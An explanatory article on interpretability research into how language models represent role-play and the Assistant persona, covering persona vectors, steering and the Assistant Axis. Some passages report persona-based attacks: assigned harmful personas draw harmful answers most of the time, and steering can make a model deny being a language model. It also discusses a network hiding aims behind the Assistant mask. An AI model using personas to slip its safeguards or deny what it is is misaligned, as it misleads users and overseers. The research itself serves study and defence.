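# Internal representations of in-character and out-of-character states in language models

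## What does it mean for a language model to be in or out of character?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude write by default in the voice of a helpful AI assistant, but they can take on another voice on request, such as that of a pirate, a therapist or John F. Kennedy. A model is in character while it writes in the requested voice, and out of character when it interrupts the fiction to write as the AI assistant. Researchers can record much of what a model computes as it writes, so they can investigate whether those computations change when the voice does, and whether an out-of-character remark reflects something already present in them before the remark began.

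In an invented example, a user designing a fantasy game asks a model for a villain's monologue. The model writes four sentences as a duke who intends to flood a valley, expressing contempt for the people who live there. Then, in brackets and in plain prose, the model writes as itself that it does not share the duke's view of these people and can make the speech milder if the user prefers. After the brackets, it resumes writing as the duke, who orders the sluices opened.

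Such an interruption is an aside, and some designers count it as a fault. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to an assigned role, includes a hostile game character whose instructions forbid it to acknowledge that it is in a game. If the reply breaks off to discuss rules or prompts, the test scores it as a clear breach. But a user who wonders what the model "really" thinks of the duke will read the same aside as the one sincere passage in the reply. How far the user can trust the aside depends on where the text comes from.

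### Predicting text, and the persona called the Assistant

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the core of such a system as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The system draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the duke's speech and the aside, and nothing in the loop itself marks where one speaker stops and the other starts.

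The first stage of training, pre-training, produces a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts a huge body of human writing well. To predict a story, a model has to keep track of what each character wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David giving a lukewarm reference, which is hard to write without some representation of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

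A base model has no default persona. Developers can get a rough one by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-training then changes the network's parameters to make the Assistant's lines more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. The Assistant is still a persona whose lines the model predicts, though the model has been trained unusually heavily to produce it. When the model breaks off the duke's speech to speak "as itself" in brackets, it is speaking as the Assistant.

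A model can also break character by dropping the Assistant persona without adopting another. Marks and colleagues describe models that, when a user asks them to repeat a word such as "company" many times, eventually produce text resembling their training data. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a message containing only an unfilled template placeholder, it responded with a long stretch of Python code. The aside about the duke is a milder break, since the Assistant replaces the duke and the duke then returns.

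### Is anyone behind the personas?

Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a dialogue system as playing a role, but more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied the part beforehand. The model settles its part as it goes, and at any moment many characters remain compatible with the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which it could not do if it had settled on one at the start. They conclude that a base model is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath its characters.

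The aside might be a reveal of this kind. The model may have held a view of the duke all along, or the view, like the object, may not have existed until the model stated it. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they warn that fine-tuning may blur the line between the simulator and the characters it simulates. Nearly every model the public uses for role-play has been fine-tuned.

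In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who has to model the characters' psychology. They hold that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the repertoire learned in pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports evidence for this view. Simple classifiers detect emotional content as accurately in the internal activity of base models as in that of their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training did not create the underlying encoding.

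Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network, as the author of its characters, has aims of its own. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the characters but has no aims. An intermediate view gives the network a small "router" that picks which persona speaks, possibly to serve a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping the user engaged. There could also be a human-like persona between the network and the Assistant, an actor who plays the Assistant and may or may not slant the performance. If the network is an operating system, the Assistant speaks in the duke's bracketed aside and no other agent is behind it, but if the network is a shoggoth, the aside could be as much of a performance as the monologue.

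One of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They wrote a message in which a user promises to assign one of two tasks by flipping a coin. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* sentence from the words "it came up". The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences evidently affect text that is not in the Assistant's voice. Either a shoggoth that has absorbed those preferences or an operating system in which the Assistant's traits have leaked into every persona would produce this result. In the duke example, leakage would only make the duke milder, without requiring any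 separate opinion of him behind the speech.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is, but the forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behavior.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a "quasi-agent" bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. In an online exchange quoted in the post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he adds that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, asks in reply what the model is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since it sounds odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. Lindsey says that whether post-training has made the Assistant different in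 kind from Kennedy is an empirical question, and that much of the evidence suggests it has not.

The post partly agrees with Chalmers. A simulated Kennedy who tries to sign a cheque will find that the world does not respond as he expects, whereas the Assistant will mostly find the users, code interpreters and files it expects. Training in contact with the world should therefore favour the Assistant as a model of what the system is. This is a reasonable argument about what training should produce, but it is not a measurement, and according to the post any internal difference is likely to be subtle and to appear in unexpected places.

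### Reading a state from numbers

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that passes each token through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how information passes between layers. Each token has a residual stream, a list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token itself. Every layer reads the list and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting values and the outputs of all earlier layers. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final sum. An activation is this list of numbers at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

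A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Much research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that meaningful properties correspond to directions in that space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some features have approximately linear directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority do. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology among the properties for which researchers have proposed directions. Looking for a direction for menace, or for being the Assistant, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), requires only the weak version, though that version does not guarantee that any particular property has a direction.

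How far an activation lies along a direction is its projection, and the arithmetic is short. Shrink the space to two dimensions. Let the direction for menace be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the activation at some word of the duke's speech be (3, 1). The projection is the dot product of the two:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

If a word inside the bracket has the activation (1, 0.5), its projection is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and we would say menace had dropped from 2.6 to 1.0. But a projection discards a lot of information. The activation (1, 2.5) also gives 2.6, so the projection doesn't show how it differs from (3, 1).

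Researchers find directions in several ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on labelled activations, with labels such as "monologue" and "aside". Its learned weights form a direction, and its accuracy on new activations measures how well the label can be predicted from them. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts where it is active. Marks and colleagues cite a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, and it also strongly controls whether a model misbehaves after training on bad examples. Such a feature would presumably also be active on the duke's lines, so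 its activity alone would not show whether the duke or the Assistant was menacing.

Probes and features show only that a property correlates with an activation. To test whether the model uses the direction, experimenters use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. For example, adding twice (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6. If the direction has the effect its name suggests, the duke becomes more menacing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effects were roughly proportional for small additions but tapered off for larger ones.

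Even a direction that passes both tests may not represent what its label suggests. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), probes pick up statistics of the answers a model is likely to give, and steering changes the distribution of those answers. On this view, a direction tracks a concept only to the extent that the researchers' labels happen to match the model's own groupings. This is a serious worry for asides, because a probe that separates the duke's monologue from the bracket may be detecting only that polite first-person sentences are about to follow.

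### What lasts from one token to the next

If a probe finds disagreement with the duke inside the aside, could the same disagreement have been present during the monologue? When a transformer computes the tenth word of the speech, it can draw only on the text so far and the cached activations from earlier tokens. Later tokens consult these activations through attention heads, which Elhage and colleagues describe as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The model can recompute everything in the cache. If the cache is deleted, running the same network over the same words produces the same values. A "lasting" state must therefore sit in the cached activations of earlier tokens, or the model must recompute it at each new token.

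The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a chatbot's character does not persist at all, because different steps of one conversation may run in different data centres with only the transcript in common. He compares the user to a patient who sees a new doctor at every visit. Even complete notes do not turn the new doctor into the old one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the comparison fails for copies of the same model. Two copies have identical weights and the same dispositions given the same transcript, as if the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first. They concede that this reply does not cover a conversation whose steps go to different models. For that case, they argue that a character always exists between the user and the model, not inside the network, much as the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons exist between the players.

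Their reply seems right on the narrower point. Running the same network on the transcript fully restores its internal state, whereas medical notes can't fully restore a doctor's state of mind. But this doesn't show that the network's state contains a stance, because the model could be recomputing only a representation of the duke at each token of the monologue.

### Three accounts of the aside

A shift in activations when the bracket opens could have three explanations. On the *wording account*, the shift reflects only the aside's wording, meaning its bracket, plain register and polite offer. On the *current-role account*, it reflects the role that governs the next words and ends when that role ends. On the *lasting-stance account*, the model represents its own stance towards the duke throughout the fiction, and the aside expresses that stance. These accounts predict different activations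 across the three stretches of the reply.

| Account | Before, on the duke's lines | During the aside | After the duke resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No sign of a stance of the model's own | A shift that follows the phrasing, whoever the speaker is | The shift fades as the duke's diction returns |
| Current-role | The duke's role, with perhaps a change just before the bracket | The Assistant's role, however the aside is phrased | The duke's role again |
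| Lasting-stance | The stance is already readable, even in replies where no aside ever comes | The same stance, possibly stronger because it now drives the words | The stance stays readable beneath the duke's lines |

All of them predict a shift during the aside, so comparing activations inside the bracket with those outside it, the most obvious experiment, cannot distinguish between them. Separating wording from role requires varying the words and the speaker independently. For example, the duke might say in brackets, as a trick on his prisoners, that he does not mean a word of it. If the shift reflects wording, it should appear there too, but if it reflects the current role, it should be mostly absent.

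Distinguishing a lasting stance from the current role requires looking at what happens before and after the aside. At the token just before the bracket, the model already has to predict the bracket, so a change one or two tokens early is not evidence of a lasting stance. Later tokens can attend to the aside, so a stance detected in the duke's final lines may only reflect what the Assistant has just written. A monologue with no aside would be the clearest test. Even there, finding that the model represents the passage as fiction would not be enough, because the user's request already identifies the speaker as a villain. Evidence for a lasting stance would have to show something that belongs to the model's own view, such as disagreement with the speaker.

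An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes fairly close. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces a tool that ranks words by how strongly an activation inclines the model to say them, now or later. The researchers instructed the model to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet, and applied the tool at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked near the top. They did not when the instructions identified the speaker as Claude, and they never did in the base model on the same transcripts. Since "disclaimer" occurred nowhere in those transcripts, the model could not have been repeating it from the text. Post-training had added something about how the Assistant relates to the other characters. This is the sort of asymmetry that Lindsey had called an empirical matter.

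The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the model represents the coming reply as a departure from what it would say by default. This somewhat favours the lasting-stance account. But the measurement was taken at the start of the turn, before any of the reply was generated, so it doesn't show whether anything similar persists into the duke's fourth sentence. The interpretation is also compatible with the current-role account, since a model that is about to take up a role may well represent, at that moment, how far the role is from its usual one.

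## How are character traits read from a model's activations?

In the earlier example of the duke's menace, the direction (0.6, 0.8) was given. In practice, researchers have to find it first, and the most widely used method comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. Despite its name, a persona vector is a direction that corresponds to one character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and not to a whole character.

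The paper studied two small models whose parameters anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists the seven traits the paper studied. The main ones were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and hallucination (making up facts), and supplementary analyses added optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

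### From a description to a direction

The method starts from a trait's name and a short description. From these, a capable language model writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), forty questions whose answers could show the trait, and a scoring guide. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. One of the questions for the trait "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

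Researchers use half of the questions to build the vector and the other half to test it. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the method, the model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. Five prompts and twenty questions give 1,000 responses on each side. A judge model then scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard responses that don't match their prompt, such as a kind answer to a prompt that calls for evil.

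For each remaining response x, the researchers average the residual-stream activations over all its tokens at one layer, which gives h(x). The persona vector is the difference between two means:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum is over D⁺, the responses that express the trait, and the second is over D⁻, the responses that do not. For example, in two dimensions, if the activations average (4, 3) for the menacing responses and (1, −1) for the harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the menace direction (0.6, 0.8).

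Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely removes the subject matter and leaves whatever differs consistently between the two sets. That should include the trait, but it can also include tone of voice or traces of the different instructions the model received.

The method also depends on the model producing examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there was nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant did work in the original model, which suggests that the original had the direction all along and the refusals only kept the method from finding it.

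Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, met a milder form of the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and solved it with role-play. They told the model that it was, for example, Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. They built vectors for 385 traits and compared which traits went together in the model with which went together in millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. On the 220 traits for which every version of the prompt worked, the two patterns correlated at 0.78 with character names in the prompts and 0.64 without them. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something close to what people mean by the trait words, but it does not show that the model uses the vectors when it writes.

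### Forecasting a reply before it begins

Chen and colleagues tested whether a persona vector could be used to predict a trait before it appeared in a reply. They used prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. They projected the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, onto the vector. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the correlation between this projection and the judge's score for the reply was between 0.75 and 0.83.

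So the activations contain usable information about the coming reply. But most of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker within a single type. Chen and colleagues caution that the method may be less reliable for subtle changes than for explicit ones.

Projections and trait scores can correlate strongly across all prompts even when they are uncorrelated within each group of prompts. Suppose three prompts encourage menace and produce projections of 8, 9 and 10, with trait scores of 80, 90 and 80. Three others discourage it and produce projections of 1, 2 and 3, with scores of 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97 across all six prompts but zero within each group. The projection distinguishes the prompts that encourage menace from those that discourage it, but doesn't predict how menacing the model will be within either group. The real within-group correlations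 did not fall to zero, so the vectors seem to measure some disposition as well as the instruction, but the overall correlations overstate how closely they track it.

Some later checks cannot distinguish a trait from the wording of the prompt that asks for it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested its vectors on system prompts written to call for a trait at one of five levels, and found that the projections rose roughly in line with the level. A direction that only tracked how strongly the prompt was worded would pass the same test.

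Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, averaged their projections over the tokens of the reply instead. They built a vector for altruism and had Qwen2.5-7B play simple economic games under eleven conditions: five prompts urging generosity, five urging self-interest, and no prompt. The generosity prompts raised both the projections and a judge's ratings of altruism. The self-interest prompts gave results similar to those with no prompt, so the direction may measure altruism without measuring its opposite. Sun and Zhang took these readings while the model was writing its answer, so the readings describe the answer rather than predict it.

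In the duke's case, the projection at the last prompt token would probably be high, because the user asked for a villain's monologue. It would correctly predict a menacing reply, but it could not explain why one reply contains an aside and another does not. The activation at that token is the same each time the user regenerates the reply from the same request, so at most it could predict how often asides occur.

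### What changes when researchers add the vector

Sun and Zhang also steered the model with their altruism vector. In their version of the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when they added three times the altruism vector to its activations. The model had no instruction to be generous, so this effect cannot come from recognising one.

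However, the vector changed the model's language more reliably than its choices. In another game, the model had to compensate a player it had harmed. Under the strongest steering, the judge's ratings of altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%. A vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed its trust, the steered model spoke of rebuilding confidence but then sent cautious amounts.

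*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) may explain this gap. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to individual attention heads. In both models that Chen and colleagues had studied, three heads in a single layer contributed most to all six traits tested. Disabling high-contribution heads, beginning with those three, sharply reduced the traits even when the model was prompted to show them, while its scores on a general knowledge test stayed stable. Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content.

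This matters for asides because a bracket abruptly changes the style of the text. If a persona vector mostly measures style, its projection would fall at the bracket even if only the wording had changed. But Izawa and colleagues also found that steering towards harmful traits had side effects on other abilities, which suggests that harmful replies involve more than style and draw on circuits used for reasoning and following instructions.

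Steering the whole residual stream, which is the usual method, can also damage the text. Among outputs that stayed reasonably coherent, Izawa and colleagues could raise Qwen's average humour score to only 17.8 out of 100 this way. Steering just the three heads raised it to 60.7. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely reflected the damage, because the model could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when its prose was incoherent.

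Some traits hardly respond to steering, often because the model already shows them. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. By that standard, 24 of the 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits related to carrying out tasks. Steering produced the largest gains for traits that the trained assistant normally avoids, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Much of what a user would call the Assistant's character may therefore be hard to detect by steering, because it is always present.

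### Shifts produced by training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rates fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters, above steering as a way to give the model a character. Persona vectors can track some of the effects of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained models on data that brought out various traits, then measured how far the activations at the last prompt token had moved along each trait's vector. This shift correlated with the trait's strength in the trained model's replies at between 0.76 and 0.97. The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the strength of other traits, at a lower 0.34 to 0.86, which suggests that traits tend to change together.

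The same thing happened in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which reused the seven traits. Supervised fine-tuning on human examples produced shifts of 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness, 2.1 towards apathy, 1.6 towards humour and 1.5 towards evil, and lowered optimism. Two other training methods kept all seven traits within about 0.3. It would be odd to describe bad advice as both evil and humorous, and when evil rises together with impoliteness, the change may mean little more than a blunter manner.

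Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, show how much a vector's effects can differ from what its label suggests. In three models, fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Tang and colleagues then repeated the training with the trait's vector added to the activations, and removed the vector afterwards. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, training will change the parameters less to produce it.

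The hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination. At the highest strength, the three models still hallucinated at rates of 70% or more, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and dropped steeply in the other two. Each figure comes from a single training run, and part of the drop probably came from reversing damage that the hallucination data had done to the model's refusals. Even so, movement along the direction labelled "hallucination" is poor evidence that hallucination itself changed.

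The vectors for ordinary personality traits overlap less. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlated at 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also raised carelessness, though by less than it raised nervousness.

### Whose villainy does the vector measure?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that an "evil" vector measures evil in the Assistant, even though the extraction recipe instructs the Assistant itself to behave badly. The researchers extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at many points in its pre-training, before it had any Assistant persona. Since such a model does not reliably follow system prompts, they described a third person called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the text about what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the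 first 0.22% of pre-training. Adding these vectors to the finished, instruction-tuned model made its own replies take on the trait.

A direction learned from a story about Alex changes how the Assistant behaves. The network seems to use one general representation of evil conduct both for characters it narrates and when it speaks as the Assistant. This fits the persona selection model, in which the Assistant draws on the same repertoire as every other character. If so, a high projection onto the direction doesn't show which character is evil, or whether that character is the Assistant.

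Geng and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They built their vectors from first-person answers, then had the model read lines spoken by 256 fictional characters who were not used in the extraction, without playing a character itself. The median correlation between the projected traits and human ratings of the characters was 0.33 across all 385 traits, and 0.40 across the 195 traits on which the model and the raters agreed best. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the vectors were detecting personality from the way the characters spoke. Reading the duke's monologue in a pasted document would presumably raise the projection too, though perhaps by a different amount.

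The vectors failed most clearly for characters whose speech gives a misleading impression of their personality. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined, but the raters saw him as a spontaneous goof-off. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, though the raters thought him warm. Geng and colleagues conclude that the projections measure a "speech persona", the personality that a character's words convey. A duke who ordered the flood in gracious, regretful prose might therefore score as kinder than any reader would judge him.

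A menace vector applied to the duke's reply would probably show the same pattern as the invented numbers, with a high projection during the monologue (2.6), a lower one inside the bracket (1.0) and a rise when the duke returns. This pattern would be equally consistent with a harmless Assistant voicing a menacing duke and with an Assistant that had turned menacing and then pretended otherwise in the bracket, because the speech is villainous and the aside is polite in both cases.

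Even the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model is speaking as the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, has a different direction when the model is playing someone else. If menace lay along (0.8, 0.6) while the model wrote as the duke, the activation (3, 1) would have a projection of 3.0 instead of 2.6. Part of any change at the bracket could therefore come from using the same vector for both speakers.

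Models partly track who has which trait. Besides their altruism vector, Sun and Zhang built a second vector for the expectation that *other* players would be altruistic. Steering with the second vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the first did, and the changes were more often in the intended direction. The two vectors overlapped but were not identical.

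In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined how a model keeps track of several people's traits. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight people, each described in four sentences that implied a trait without naming it, and trained probes on the activations at the full stops. While the model was reading about one person, the probes could recover that person's trait almost perfectly, and could also recover the previous person's trait. The model represented the current and previous person's traits along largely unrelated directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity "slots".

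Bogdan and Lindsey did not test whether a model represents speakers in role-play the way it represents the people in these lists. If it does, the duke's contempt could still be readable inside the bracket along a direction that an ordinary persona vector misses, and a high menace reading during the monologue would not rule out a milder Assistant represented elsewhere in the same activation. But in conversations where the user and the Assistant described themselves, the slots depended on who had come up most recently, and Bogdan and Lindsey found no sign that the model gave either self-description a special place. An Assistant that the text has not mentioned for four sentences would therefore have no reserved slot from which a probe could read its opinion.

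Researchers therefore need something other than a trait to identify the speaker. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT using sparse autoencoders. They compared the model replying as the Assistant, replying as an assigned persona (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog) and writing a story with characters in it. To avoid features that only tracked the phrasing of the request, they reworded the role-play and story instructions and kept only features that stayed active across the rewordings at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply.

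The Assistant and the assigned personas shared 30, 44 and 24 of the surviving features at an early, a middle and a late layer, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. A few features, when amplified, made the model behave more like the Assistant or admit to being an AI. At the middle and late layers, these features were active during role-play, though less than in ordinary replies, and were not active during stories. This finding rests on only five such features at the middle layer and two at the late one. If it holds, telling the model "You are the duke" may produce a villain with some of the Assistant's features still active, while asking for a story about the duke may produce a villain without them. A menace vector could give the same reading for both.

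## Is there an internal direction for being the Assistant?

The best-known candidate for a direction that identifies the speaker is the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. They studied three models with public parameters: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play many characters, then compared its activations in those roles with its activations when it was given no role.

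### From 275 roles to one axis

The 275 roles ranged from editors and consultants to jesters, oracles and ghosts. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to take it on. For every role and prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, producing 1,200 responses per role. The questions included how to prepare for future pandemics and what makes life meaningful.

A judge model then sorted the responses under three labels. A response was "fully role-playing" if the model spoke entirely as the character, for example by giving itself another name or not mentioning that it was an AI. It was "somewhat role-playing" if the model identified itself as an AI but showed some attributes of the role, for example by answering as an altruistic AI when asked to play an altruist. The third label covered refusals and replies in which the model declined the role but offered other help.

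For each role, Lu and colleagues computed role vectors by averaging the residual-stream activations over all response tokens, separately for responses that fully played the role and those that partly played it. A role could therefore have two vectors. Each is a single average, so it marks a point in activation space, unlike a persona vector, which is the difference between two averages.

The default Assistant's place, d, is the mean activation over answers that the model gives with no role assigned. The Assistant Axis is the step to that place from the average fully played role:

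a = d − (1/R) Σ rᵢ

Here r₁ to r_R are the fully role-playing vectors. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the default answers average (6, 2) and the model has played three roles: a therapist at (5, 3), the duke at (1, 3) and a ghost at (0, 0). The roles average (2, 2), so the axis is (6, 2) − (2, 2) = (4, 0), or (1, 0) once scaled to length 1. The projections onto this axis are 6 for the default Assistant, 5 for the therapist, 1 for the duke and 0 for the ghost.

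The default Assistant must project higher on the Assistant Axis than the average role does, because the axis is defined as the difference between them. The same method would produce an axis for being a therapist. To show that the Assistant Axis reflects more than its definition, Lu and colleagues needed evidence that characters differ along it more than along most other directions, and that shifting a model's activations along it changes which character the model plays.

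### The Assistant at the edge of the cast

They analyzed the geometry with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The method uses no information about which points are supposed to resemble the Assistant.

The first component arranged the roles similarly in all three models, and the roles' positions in any two models had a correlation above 0.92. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts, hermits, bohemians and leviathans were at the other. When Lu and colleagues placed the default Assistant on this component, it lay only 0.03 from the edge of the range. So the main difference among the roles was, roughly, how much they resembled the Assistant. Although each activation has thousands of entries, only four components were needed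 to capture 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component and the Assistant Axis are related but distinct directions. Their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after both have been scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a value of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is a large overlap, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

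In another model, Llama 3.1 70B (a close relative of Llama 3.3), the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant did not fall at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis as a difference of means, which works whatever the first component is. The January abstract described the axis as the leading component of persona space, but the abstract of the ICML conference version states only that the axis exists.

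Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partially replicated this work in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two of their own independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so the smaller sample made almost no difference. They also tried the persona-vector method, contrasting the Assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, which gave a direction with a similarity of 0.831 to the published axis.

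The axis is therefore stable under resampling from the same list of roles. A different list might move it, because the axis starts from the average role and this list leans towards literary characters such as ghosts, oracles and bards. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. They also note that none of their three models was a frontier model or had been trained to reason at length before answering (they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode), so the geometry may differ in the systems that most people use.

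### Pushing a model away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose the 50 roles closest to the Assistant, such as accountant, secretary and debugger. They wrote new prompts for these roles and asked the models five questions, including "What is your name?" and "Are you role-playing?" Without steering, the models often answered as an AI even when prompted to play a role. For example, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when prompted to be a secretary.

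When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, the secretary role produced a character named Evelyn Carter. In the economist role, a model that had previously identified Alibaba as its developer produced a character from São Paulo, and the debugger role produced Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Qwen, Gemma and Llama all took on new identities more often under this steering. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human past, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities. Llama adopted other personas most often, and these were about evenly split between human and nonhuman.

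Stronger steering also made Gemma's and Llama's style theatrical and mystical, almost regardless of the role. As a strategic planner, Llama gave its name as Ethan Thompson without steering. Under strong steering, it gazed into "the whispers of the cosmos" and gave its name as Ka'zion. In a summary of the study, Anthropic suggests that the models may share some behaviour at the extreme of average role-playing. If so, steering a model away from the Assistant also pushes it towards a particular kind of character.

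Steering along the axis can stop a model from admitting that it is a language model, an admission that an out-of-character aside depends on. When Llama was playing an engineer and was asked whether it was a large language model, it replied, "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". After steering, it denied being a language model. This does not show that natural asides begin with movement along the axis, since there may be other ways to produce the same words.

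Steering in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, made models more resistant to roles. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 prompts that assigned a harmful persona and then asked a question in its area of expertise. Without steering, the three models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without it. Steering significantly reduced the harmful responses. The models mostly redirected the answer instead, and only occasionally refused.

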